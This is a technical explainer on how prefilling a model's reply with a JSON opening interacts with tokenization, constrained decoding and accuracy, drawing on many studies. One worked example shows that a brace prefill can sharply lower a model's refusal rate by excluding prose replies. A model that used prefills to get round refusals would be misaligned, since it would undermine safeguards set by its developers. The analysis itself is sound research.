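# Format Prefixes in Language Models: How a Partial JSON Opening Affects Accuracy, Refusals, Uncertainty and Hidden Behaviour

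## What a format prefix is and how it reaches the model

A format prefix is a short piece of text that a developer puts at the start of a language model's reply so that the model has to continue in a particular format. The standard example is a single opening brace, `{`, which begins an object in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data as named fields with values. Developers use the prefix because programs that read a model's output need only the data, and chat models tend to surround it with conversational text.

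A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The surrounding software picks one token, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Each token becomes input to every later step, and the model cannot delete it.

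### One sequence with markers in it

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's open-source library for running models, stresses that chat models still work by continuing a sequence, as they did before chat training. A chat template joins the messages into that sequence and adds control tokens that mark where each turn starts and whose turn it is. Formats differ even between models derived from the same model, and a model performs far worse when it receives the wrong control tokens.

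Just before generation, the template normally adds a marker that opens the turn of the "assistant", the usual name for the model's role. If the developer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. In *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, an auditing agent can deliberately give the model the marker for a user's turn so that it writes the user's side of the conversation. A reply ends when the model generates an end-of-sequence token or, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, when it reaches a length limit.

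A prefill is text that someone other than the model writes into the assistant's turn, after the opening marker and with no end marker. In Hugging Face's library, a developer writes an assistant message containing, for example, `{"name": "` and switches on a setting that removes the end marker. The model then completes the JSON string. With a hosted model, if the provider still allows prefills, the developer sends a list of messages that ends with an assistant message. Earlier assistant messages need not come from the model either, as Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* points out, but they are not prefills because those turns are finished.

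When a model predicts the next token, it gets no separate input showing who wrote each earlier token. A brace that the developer typed is the same token in the same position as one the model generated, so the model continues from it as if it had written it. The wording of a longer prefill might still reveal who wrote it, but this would need to be tested.

Prefills can supply content as well as format. An example in Anthropic's primer falls between the two. The prompt is a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", the prefill is "The answer is (", and the model may add only one token, which is almost certain to be a letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes what can go wrong without a prefill. If a reply begins "A possible answer could be C", software that reads only the first token records A instead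 of C.

### Extracting a product's details

An older Anthropic guide to prefilling uses the example of extracting a product's name, size, price and colour from a short advertisement. The advertisement describes the SmartHome Mini, a home assistant that is five inches wide, costs $49.99 and comes in black or white. The user asks for the details as a JSON object.

Without a prefix, the example reply opens with "Here's the extracted information in JSON format:". It then gives the JSON inside a code fence (the triple backticks that set off code in Markdown), repeats the same details in a list and offers further help. With `{` as a prefix, the reply continues directly with the field `"name"`, gives the other three fields and stops at the closing brace.

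The difference starts in the first-token distribution, which is the probability the model gives each possible token at the point where its own writing begins. When the reply is empty, the likely first tokens are "Here", a code fence and perhaps a brace. After the brace, "Here" would make no sense, and the likely tokens are a quotation mark that begins a field name, or a line break and indentation.

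These distributions can be extremely lopsided. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured an average probability of 0.995 for the chat-trained Gemma 4 31B's most likely opening token, and about 3 in 10 million for its twentieth most likely. So a developer who prefills an opening may be supplying what the model would have written anyway, or something it would almost never write by itself.

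*Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026) uses a prefix that matches how its model normally begins its replies. The model checks text for unsupported passages and lists them in JSON, and on the development data its ordinary replies all began with the same seven tokens, `{"hallucinated_spans":`. The experimenters supplied those tokens, which set the syntax but not the decision, and let the model generate one more from the full vocabulary. An empty list counted as no alarm, a list with an item as an alarm, and anything else as invalid.

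In the product example, an opening brace alone doesn't determine the field names or the types of their values. The user asked for the "color", but both of Anthropic's example replies name the field `colors` and give it a list of two values. A program that looks up `color` would find nothing. The price comes back as the text "$49.99", which a program expecting a number would reject. The brace also doesn't prevent a missing comma, a reply that hits its length limit halfway through an object, or a remark after the closing brace. A longer prefix such as `{"name": "` fixes the first field but leaves the rest open.

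Moonshot AI's *Partial Mode*, which documents the same extraction task for its Kimi K3 model, warns that the returned text lacks the prefilled brace, so the developer has to put it back before parsing. Anthropic's older guide rules out prefills that end in a space. Groq's *Assistant Message Prefilling* uses an opening code fence labelled as JSON as the prefix, and the software stops generation as soon as the model writes the closing fence, which prevents closing remarks in a way that a brace alone cannot.

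### Four ways to commit a model to a format

A format prefix is one of several tools for getting a model to answer in a particular format. These tools act on different things, and experiments on "structured output" have used all of them.

A **format request** is an instruction in the prompt, such as "reply only with a JSON object". It often comes with a schema, which describes the fields the output must contain, with their types and allowed values. Nothing enforces the request. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a schema and asked for JSON only. Between 3.5% and 66.1% of attempts failed validation, depending on the model. The schemas also limited length and set rules for forming identifiers, so valid JSON could still fail. The most common failure was the code fence, and the worst model, Claude Haiku 4.5, opened all 475 of its first attempts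 with one.

A brace prefix would have prevented those fences, since the reply would already have started with the brace, but it would have fixed only some of the failures. When Verma stripped the fences from the failed outputs, 48% passed, and nearly all the rest had text that was too long.

How often a plain request for JSON fails depends heavily on the model and on how strict the parser is. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report in *When Correct Isn't Usable* that, under a minimal JSON instruction, the older GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B wrapped every reply to the GSM8K problems in code fences. A strict parser could read none of the replies, although 95.7% and 88.4% of the answers, respectively, were correct. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment tasks, used a parser that accepts fences. Most current models produced readable JSON at least 97.8% of the time on it, but MiniMax-M3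 did so only 34% of the time. In *LatentMD* (2026), every model produced valid JSON at every depth of nesting tested, which suggests that these failures don't come from difficulty matching braces.

A **format prefix** is text placed at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. The prompt can stay unchanged, and every token remains available at every generation step. The prefix guarantees only that the assembled reply begins with the given text.

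**Constrained decoding** limits which tokens the software may pick. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark of six constrained-decoding programs, defines it as masking out, at each step, the tokens that would break the constraints. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a schema with a single numeric field, `value`. At the start, the software allows `{`, `{"` as one token, and a few variants. Once the model has written `{"val`, another opening brace is no longer legal, so the software must recompute the list of legal tokens after every step. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest. On OpenAI's test of complicated schemas, a model reached 93% compliance with training alone and 100% with the mask added.

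For the SmartHome Mini, a mask built from a schema that requires a `color` field and allows no extra fields would make `colors` impossible. It would not prevent a wrong price, because the schema allows any number of the right type. Guarantees also vary by product. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the company's earlier JSON mode ensures that the output is valid JSON but not that it fits the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists exceptions even for schema-based masking: a refusal takes precedence over the schema, a length limit can cut the object short, and a value from a fixed list may be capitalized differently than in the schema.

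A **forced tool call** is an API setting that makes the model reply with a structured call to a tool (a function the developer has described) instead of free text. The tool need not do anything. A developer could define one named `record_product` with four parameters and just read the arguments the model supplies. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, Anthropic's API writes the tool descriptions into a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and then prefills the reply so that a tool call must come next. The model therefore gives no explanation first, even if the user asks for one. The arguments are guaranteed to fit the schema only if the developer also turns on strict mode.

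| Method | What it changes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Format request | The prompt | Nothing |
| Format prefix | The reply so far | The reply begins with the given text |
| Constrained decoding | The allowed tokens | A completed reply fits the grammar or schema, with the product's stated exceptions |
| Forced tool call (Anthropic's version) | The prompt and the reply so far; in strict mode also the allowed tokens | A tool call; arguments that fit the schema only in strict mode |

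Products can combine methods that the table lists in separate rows. For instance, Anthropic's structured outputs add a system prompt explaining the expected format, so a developer who turns on the mask also changes the prompt. If accuracy then drops, the cause may be the added prompt rather than the mask.

Many recent models write reasoning text, called thinking, before their visible reply. According to Hugging Face's guide, prefilling the visible reply closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so a brace placed there both sets the format and prevents the model from thinking first. Anthropic's mask applies only to the final response, while its forced tool calls do not work with thinking. Two experiments that both report on "JSON output" can therefore differ in whether the model reasoned beforehand, and that difference could easily affect the results more than the braces do.

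### Behaviour and computation

This raises two questions. The first is how each kind of commitment affects a model's accuracy, its errors, its tendency to express doubt or refuse, and any behaviour that appears only in certain formats. The second is whether the commitment changes the computation that produces the answer or only the answer's wording. For the SmartHome Mini, it plausibly changes only the wording, because the price is in the advertisement and the model copies it into a sentence or a field.

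The effect of a prefix is less obvious when the model has to work out the answer. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, made replies from Olmo-3-7B, a base model without chat training, start with two fixed tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". Accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, with the model's weights unchanged and no instruction to reason. The opening may matter less for chat models. In the Gemma 4 experiment, forcing the base version to start with its twentieth-ranked token instead of its top-ranked one cut correct answers on GSM8K from 70% to 55%, but the chat-trained version's accuracy stayed nearly flat across the alternatives.

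Neither experiment set out to test a format, which, unlike an odd first word, can dictate where the answer goes. After "Okay", a model can reason at any length before answering. After `{`, it can still do so if the first field is meant for reasoning, as in a schema in OpenAI's announcement that puts `reasoning_steps` before `answer`. After `{"answer": `, the answer comes next, so the model has to do any working it needs before it writes another word.

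## What probability theory says about fixing the first tokens

A model's probability for a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the chain rule of probability. If a reply consists of an opening s followed by a remainder u, the product splits where they join:

P(s, then u) = P(s) × P(u after s)

Dividing by P(s) gives

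P(u after s) = P(s, then u) / P(s)

The prompt is the same throughout. The left-hand side of the second equation is the distribution a developer samples from after writing s into the reply. The right-hand side is the share of replies continuing with u among those that begin with s when the model answers without a prefix. So sampling after a prefix gives the same results as letting the model answer freely many times and keeping only the replies that begin with s.

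Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, describe the slow version as a loop that samples a reply, accepts it if it begins with the wanted string s, and otherwise tries again. A prefix reaches the same distribution in one attempt, but only if the sampling software gives s some chance of appearing in a free reply and s splits into the same tokens when the developer writes it as when the model does.

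### How a brace can cut refusals

Suppose a model receives a request that it usually declines. In this invented example, 70% of replies written without a prefix are refusals in prose, 6% are JSON objects with an error field, and 24% are JSON objects with an answer. If the developer supplies an opening brace, only the JSON replies remain, which made up 30% of the original total.

| Reply | Share of free replies | Share after an opening brace |
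|---|---|---|
| Refusal in prose | 70% | 0% |
| JSON with an error field | 6% | 20% |
| JSON with an answer | 24% | 80% |

Starting the response with a brace lowers the model's refusal rate from 76% to 20% without changing any preference. The model already declined 20% of the time when it chose to write JSON, and the brace rules out the format in which nearly all of the refusals occurred.

The same brace could as easily make declining more common. If the free replies were 70% prose answers, 24% JSON errors and 6% JSON answers, it would raise the rate of declining from 24% to 80%. If the model declined equally often in prose and in JSON, the brace would not change that rate. The effect depends on how closely format and content are related in the free replies, and only measured refusal rates can show this for a real model.

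This arithmetic does not apply to asking for a format in the prompt, because changing the prompt can change every share in the table, including the one-in-five rate of refusals among JSON responses.

The equation also doesn't show whether the brace affects the model's computation. In the free replies that began with a brace, the model had that brace in its input while it generated the rest, so the brace itself may have made an answer more likely. Alternatively, the model may already have been likely to answer before it generated the first token, and begun with a brace because it usually presents answers in JSON. Both explanations are consistent with the same 20%.

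### Openings the model would not have written

The equation holds for any opening with a probability above zero, but the comparison with free replies becomes useless in practice when the opening is rare enough. In the Gemma 4 experiment, an experimenter would need more than three million free replies to expect one that began with the twentieth-ranked opening token. The model has probably also had little training on continuing from such a rare opening.

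*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) argues that forcing a model to begin with JSON can make its answers worse. If the model would naturally write "The answer is 14.", an opening brace may be very improbable. Forcing the brace, the field name and the quotation marks takes the model through a series of unlikely prefixes, which can shift its probabilities for the answer. In the paper's example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x and reply with a JSON object containing a single answer field. It answered 27, with a probability of 0.46. When it first wrote an unrestricted draft, it gave the correct answer, 14, a probability of almost 1.

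Reddy and colleagues used constrained decoding, which has the same effect as a prefix wherever the schema allows only one next token. I would be more cautious about the cause. The draft made the braces more likely, but it also gave the model space to solve the equation. The wrong answer, 27, is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate result, so the error looks more like unfinished working than confusion over punctuation.

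Sampling settings can make some prefixes impossible in free replies. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. With p at 0.95, an opening token with a probability of 0.995 would be the only one left, as it would under greedy decoding. Every free reply would begin with that token, so for a prefix s that begins with a different one, P(s) would be zero and there would be no replies to select from. A developer can still use that prefix, because the software inserts it without sampling. The model then continues from an opening that it never produces in ordinary use with those settings, so free replies cannot show how it behaves after that opening, however many are collected.

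### Prefixes that end inside a token

The equation applies to sequences of tokens, but developers write prefixes as characters. Vieira and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model gave " one" a probability of 0.98 as the next token. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 5 in 10 million, and the most likely continuation became "ills of the world are seen".

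This happens because GPT-2's vocabulary joins a space to the word that follows it. In training, the model normally saw " one" as a single token, so a separate space was a sign that something else came next. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect inside a word. After "natural language processin", a small Llama model gave the letter "g" a probability of 0.002. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, always encodes " processing" as one token, so seeing the word in pieces was evidence that "g" would not come next.

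This is why Anthropic's older guide ruled out prefills that end in a space. The same problem is harder to see in JSON, where tokenizers often merge punctuation into a single token such as `{"`. Suppose 30% of free replies begin with a brace, 27% with the merged token and 3% with a lone brace followed by a line break. A developer who supplies a lone brace gets replies drawn only from the 3%. If refusals are more or less common in that 3% than in the 27%, the refusal arithmetic above gives the wrong number.

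Moving the end of the prefix doesn't always help. In `{"name": "`, the final quotation mark may belong in the same token as the start of the value. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a token that contains both the quotation mark and the word "London". Indentation can cause a similar problem. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) points out that a tokenizer may group several spaces into one token and that a prompt can stop partway through the group.

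Xu and colleagues measured how much less accurately models continue program code when the supplied text ends partway through a token. They asked models to repeat a snippet and supplied the beginning of the repetition, stopping after a punctuation mark that normally sits inside a longer token. Qwen3-32B continued correctly 5% of the time, compared with 88% when they moved the cut back to the nearest token boundary. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, possibly because the larger ones have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text.

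These figures probably overstate the risk for a JSON prefix. Copying code has one correct continuation, whereas after a lone brace the model can start a new line and still write valid JSON. But the conditions for the problem are common, since with most of the tokenizers Xu and colleagues examined, at least half of the punctuation marks in code ended in the middle of a token. Chat models normally avoid the problem because a control token separates the prompt from the reply. A prefill lacks this protection because it ends inside the reply, after the control token.

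One remedy, called token healing, removes the last token of the prefix and lets the model choose a new one that starts with the removed text. This restores the proverb, but the method fails when more than one token needs to be removed. Given "Hello, worl", for example, GPT-2 still produces "Hello, worlwide". Exact methods consider every way of splitting the text into tokens that is consistent with the given characters. One of them, ByteSampler, raised Qwen3-32B to 100% on the code task, compared with 94% for token healing, and needs about one extra run of the model per prompt. A JSON mask also avoids part of the problem because it can allow both the lone brace and the merged token at the first step, so the model can use whichever it normally would.

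### Why masking gives different odds

Constrained decoding applies a grammar at each step, before the rest of the reply has been generated. So, unlike fixing the first tokens, it isn't equivalent to keeping the replies that fit and discarding the rest.

Suppose a model begins its reply with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. The probability that the reply then ends in a way the grammar allows is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Without constraints, 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of replies would therefore be valid and begin with A, and 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% would be valid and begin with B. If the developer kept only the valid replies, 6 out of every 42, or about 14%, would begin with A.

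Step-by-step masking picks A 60% of the time. Both letters can lead to a valid reply, so the mask removes nothing at the first step and leaves the model's probability for A unchanged. At the next step, the mask removes 90% of the probability of what the model would have written after A and scales up the remaining 10% to total 100%. The software never goes back to lower the probability of A to account for this.

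Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed this effect in Mixtral-8x7B. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in a 1, and without constraints it complied about 90% of the time. When they used a mask to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1, the rate fell to 30%. The model is about equally likely to start with either digit, and once it starts with 0, the only string the grammar allows is 00000, which breaks the instruction. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the general point using a language with two valid strings, "a" and "ba".

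In symbols, let Z be the share of the model's probability that the mask leaves in place at a given step. Reddy and colleagues call this the feasible mass. For any valid reply y,

P(y under the mask) = P(y when free) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where T is the number of tokens in y. Exact conditioning would divide every valid reply by the same number, the total probability of valid replies, which is 0.42 in the example. Masking divides replies that begin with A by 0.1 and those that begin with B by 0.9. The two methods agree only when this product is the same for every valid reply. A fixed opening is one such case, provided that the grammar leaves the rest of the reply unrestricted and everything splits into the usual tokens.

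Reddy and colleagues measure the harm by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, from the free distribution. Each step adds log(1/Z), so a brace with a small probability adds a lot. In the example with A and B, masking gives a divergence of 1.42 (in natural logarithms), but exact conditioning already gives 0.87. Only the difference of 0.55 comes from deciding step by step. The other 0.87 comes from requiring a valid reply at all, and using a prefix adds this divergence too.

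### Correcting the odds

Park and colleagues use the term grammar-aligned decoding for sampling that aims to give each valid reply a probability proportional to the one it had without the constraint. At every step, this requires the probability that the model, if left unconstrained after a given token, would finish with a valid reply. They call this probability expected future grammaticality. It is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Multiplying the model's own probabilities by these numbers gives 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B, so the correct probability of A is 0.06/0.42, or about 14%. Ordinary masking can be seen as a crude version of this method that uses 1 for every token from which a valid ending is still possible.

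Nobody can calculate this number efficiently for a real model, because it depends on every possible continuation, and the probability of each later token depends on all the tokens before it. Sampling freely and rejecting invalid replies is exact, but it becomes impractically slow when most replies are invalid.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, learns the numbers from its own samples. If its first sample starts with A, it records that only 0.1 of the probability after A was valid, and lowers A's weight from 0.6 to 0.06. B keeps its full weight of 0.4 until it is sampled, so A has a 13% chance on the next draw. Once ASAp has also sampled B, it lowers B's weight to 0.36 and reaches the exact answer. The method is of limited use to a developer who wants only one reply, because the first sample is no better than ordinary masking.

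With a realistic grammar, the learning can take very long. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can correct for it, so it slows down when many different errors are possible. In a test with a full grammar for SQL, a database language, *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) measured about 84 minutes for a single ASAp sample. The paper's own method, which uses a small correction model trained once in advance, took 3 to 4 seconds. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one sample to another so that the samples gradually approach the right distribution.

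Even a perfect correction only restores the model's own probabilities, which may favour the wrong answer. If A were correct in the example above, plain masking would be right 60% of the time and exact conditioning 14%. The distortion may also matter less in practice than the mathematics suggests. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes only a minor part of its measured accuracy loss to the distortion.

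### A proof that masking does no harm

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot lower expected accuracy, using the same equation that Reddy and colleagues use to explain why masking does harm. Each Z is a share of the total probability, so it is at most 1, and so is the product of all of them. When y is the correct answer, dividing its probability by that product cannot make it smaller, and makes it larger if the mask removes anything along the way to that answer.

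The proof and the distortion are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with free generation, while Park and colleagues compare it with exact conditioning. Without the mask, the model produced valid replies beginning with A 6% of the time and valid replies beginning with B 36% of the time. With the mask, these figures are 60% and 40%. Both rise because the mask removes invalid replies, but almost all of the increase is in replies beginning with A. If B is the correct answer, masking improves accuracy from 36% to 40%, whereas exact conditioning would have improved it to 86%.

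The proof covers sampling, but its conclusion also holds for greedy decoding, which Nguyen and colleagues used in their standard experiments. If the model's greedy answer is correct and the mask allows every token in it, each of those tokens is still the most probable one at its step, so the masked answer is identical.

The result assumes that the prompt is the same with and without the mask, which is not the case with Anthropic's structured outputs. The proof also treats the model's reasoning as fixed and masks only the final answer. For constraints that cover the reasoning as well, Nguyen and colleagues find no general rule. A constraint hurts if it excludes every good line of reasoning and helps if it leaves only good ones, but anything in between could help or hurt.

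The mask must also allow the correct answer. The proof assumes that only one string of tokens is correct, but real questions have several acceptable ones. A schema that allows only whole numbers will exclude 3.5, and it may also exclude "14 dollars" where a human marker would have accepted it.

The strictest assumption is the marking rule used by Nguyen and colleagues, which counts a reply as wrong if the program cannot parse it in the required format, even when the answer inside is correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model puts its JSON in a code fence in 80% of free replies and starts with a bare brace in the other 20%. Correct fenced replies make up 64% of all replies, and correct bare ones make up 12%. A parser that accepts fences would record an accuracy of 76%, and a strict parser would record 12%. A mask that forbids the fence leaves only the bare JSON, of which 60%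 is correct. The mask therefore raises measured accuracy by 48 points under the strict parser but lowers it by 16 points under the parser that accepts fences.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that if fenced JSON is acceptable, the schema must allow it, since otherwise the mask removes correct answers and the proof no longer applies. Their strict marking rule helps to explain how Gemma 2 9B could score 0% on GSM8K when they requested JSON without a mask and 86.7% with one. Strict marking is the right standard for a developer whose program would crash on a code fence, but not for someone asking whether the format makes the model worse at arithmetic.

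The same argument works for a format prefix. If a reply counts as correct only when it begins with s, then supplying s divides the probability of a correct reply by P(s), which cannot lower it. In the refusal example, useful JSON answers rise from 24% to 80%. As before, the exception is that supplying s loses any correct answers the model would have given in prose.

### Room to reason

The proof assumes the reasoning stays the same, so it doesn't apply to a format that leaves no room for reasoning. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) covers that case. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If the grammar permits only a finite set of answers, such as yes or no, the model can generate only a fixed number of tokens, however long the question is. *CRANE* proves that such a model can solve only problems in the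 class TC⁰, which are those that a fixed-depth circuit of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on.

Banerjee and colleagues give the example of deciding whether someone can drive from one given junction to another in a network of one-way streets. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, which contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. If NL contains anything beyond TC⁰, which they describe as the common belief, then no model restricted to a bare yes or no can answer correctly for networks of every size. The limit disappears if the model can write out its reasoning before answering, because a suitable model can then imitate a general-purpose computer by writing one token for each step of the computation. They show that a grammar can allow this if it has an extra rule for reasoning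 before the answer.

The result concerns what is possible in principle for inputs of any length. In practice, a model that answers in one token may still handle every network a user is likely to ask about, and a model with unlimited room for intermediate tokens may never have learned to use it. Banerjee and colleagues also leave open what happens with grammars that allow infinitely many outputs. These include any JSON schema with an unrestricted text field, such as one that puts `reasoning_steps` before `answer`, so their limit doesn't apply to that schema. The limit also doesn't depend on masking. A prefix of `{"answer": ` followed by a yes or no leaves the model just as little room for intermediate tokens, and so does a prompt that asks for one word, if the model follows it. The model regains that room if it can think before its visible reply.

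Banerjee and colleagues' experiments suggest that accuracy depends mainly on whether the model has room to reason. They tested nine models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths word problems with variables in place of numbers. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, imposing a grammar changed accuracy by between −1 and +5 percentage points. All nine models did best when they reasoned freely and the grammar applied only between the markers `<<` and `>>`, where the final expression goes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 38% this way, compared with 29% when the grammar applied from the start and 29% when it reasoned without a grammar. The gain over reasoning without a grammar fits the no-harm proof, since the expressions that model wrote without one were often malformed.

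A grammar that accepts only a single short answer both restricts the tokens and determines when the model has to stop, so comparing it with free text cannot separate the two effects. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of when models decline to call a tool, separates them by running three conditions on an identical prompt. In the first, the model has 256 tokens for an explanation. In the second, it can still choose any tokens, but the software stops it after the first line. In the third, a mask restricts that first line to a fixed list of values. The difference between the first two conditions measures the effect of having less room, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the mask.

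## Experiments on accuracy: free text against JSON and other formats

Researchers have compared free text with JSON many times, but nearly always by asking for JSON in the prompt, masking tokens, or both. The main studies of accuracy did not start the reply with an opening brace and then let the model continue freely. Their results would carry over to a format prefix to the extent that the loss of accuracy comes from having to reason inside a JSON object. Any loss caused by masking tokens would not carry over, because a prefix leaves every later token available.

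### The dispute of 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a structured format. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (working out who ends up with what after a series of swaps). In four other tasks, the models picked a label from a list.

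The models answered in free text and in JSON, XML or YAML (the last two are also notations for named fields). In some runs the team only requested the format, and in others it used "JSON mode", which for the OpenAI models meant a tool call. The team averaged scores over nine wordings of each prompt and used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answer from free-text replies, so that answers would not be marked wrong for an odd layout.

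On GSM8K, asking for JSON barely lowered accuracy for three of these four models unless the prompt also specified the fields. The last column gives the share of JSON replies that the software could not parse.

| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema | Unreadable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
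| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Claude's large drop in accuracy looks mostly like a parsing problem, since 60% of its replies couldn't be parsed. Parsing is less likely to explain GPT-3.5's 27-point drop, because nearly all of its replies parsed.

The worst results came from JSON mode on Last Letter, where GPT-3.5 scored 1.8% against 57% in free text, Gemini 0.7% against 65%, and Llama 7.6% against 70%. Tam and colleagues found that every GPT-3.5 reply put the answer field before the reason field, so the model gave the four letters before writing any working. A schema that required the reason field first would have prevented this, and so would a prefix such as `{"reason": "`. An opening brace alone would not, because the model would still choose which field came first.

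On some classification tasks, however, JSON improved accuracy. On a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini scored 42% in free text, 60% when asked for JSON and 85% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by narrowing the possible answers.

### What the critics found

The best-known reply came from dottxt, a vendor of constrained-decoding software with an interest in the outcome. *Say What You Mean*, by Kurt, examines the recorded prompts and outputs. Its main complaint, which is easy to check, is that the JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told Llama "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, listing any fields or mentioning JSON, while the free-text prompt spelled out the expected layout. Comparing them therefore measures the effect of the prompts as much as that of the format.

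Kurt also objected to using a second model to read the answers. On one set of recorded free-text replies from Llama, a strict search for the phrase the prompt had asked for gave an accuracy of 35%, partly because it missed answers such as "e-S-S-E". Claude's reading of the same replies gave 57%, and a few looser search patterns gave 61%. The method of reading the answers could therefore change the measured accuracy of free text by more than 20 points, and a developer without a second model to interpret the replies would have seen the lower figure.

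Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Masked JSON scored higher than output without the mask on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects. The Last Letter test has only 150 questions, so its four-point gain amounts to six questions.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that Kurt's "unstructured" prompt for GSM8K and Last Letter also asked for JSON and showed JSON examples. Kurt had therefore compared JSON with and without a mask, which is a fair test of the mask but not of whether free text is better than JSON. Castillo rewrote the unstructured prompt so that the model reasoned in ordinary text and finished with a line beginning "ANSWER:". Llama's results barely changed. Free text and masked JSON were within half a point of each other on GSM8K,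 and JSON stayed four points ahead on Last Letter.

The results for GPT-4o-mini were less favourable to dottxt. The model scored about the same in both formats on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects it scored 95% in free text and 90% with a schema mask. Adding three worked examples to the prompts widened the gap to 93% against 66%. All of the JSON parsed and the prompt put the reasoning first, so neither parsing errors nor answering before reasoning can explain the gap. Castillo kept adjusting the prompts but could not close it.

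*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports more faults in the original study. Two of the three task descriptions for Shuffled Objects told the model to choose from "four choices" but listed seven. Some of the worked examples came from an unrelated dataset, including a question about Ethiopian distance runners with the answer "race".

These corrections remove most of the evidence that JSON syntax itself lowered accuracy in the 2024 experiments. They do not affect Castillo's result or the large effect of the schema on GPT-3.5. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found a similar schema effect in newer models. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% on hard maths problems with free reasoning and 51% in JSON mode, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the prompt instead contained a schema 1,774 characters long, accuracy fell to 34%. GPT-4o scored 56%, 51% and 40%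 in the same three conditions. Experiments that test a format by putting a long schema in the prompt may therefore be measuring the effect of the schema.

### Separating the request from the mask

By this time, most proposed fixes targeted the mask. Lee and colleagues investigated whether the mask caused the loss of accuracy. They define the format tax as accuracy in free text minus accuracy when a format is required. In April 2026, they reported it for six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four models available only through an API.

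The models answered competition maths problems (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), and some also did writing tasks. The reasoning tests used JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The required layouts had a place for reasoning before the answer, which avoided the mistake in the GPT-3.5 runs. Each prompt included a description of the format, two worked examples, or both, and was tested with and without a mask.

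Lee and colleagues marked leniently. If a reply did not parse, they still looked for the answer in it, and for maths they had a model judge whether the answer was equivalent to the correct one. Their first, purely mechanical marking had put the average loss on maths at 10.1 points, and using the model judge reduced this to 6.6. About a third of the apparent loss came from correct answers in notation that the marking software did not recognise.

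All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average. Lee and colleagues ran 144 significance tests, one for every combination of model, task and format, with and without the mask. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results. They found 76, of which 72 were losses. Accuracy fell most consistently in maths, while only 7 of the 48 tests on the science questions were significant.

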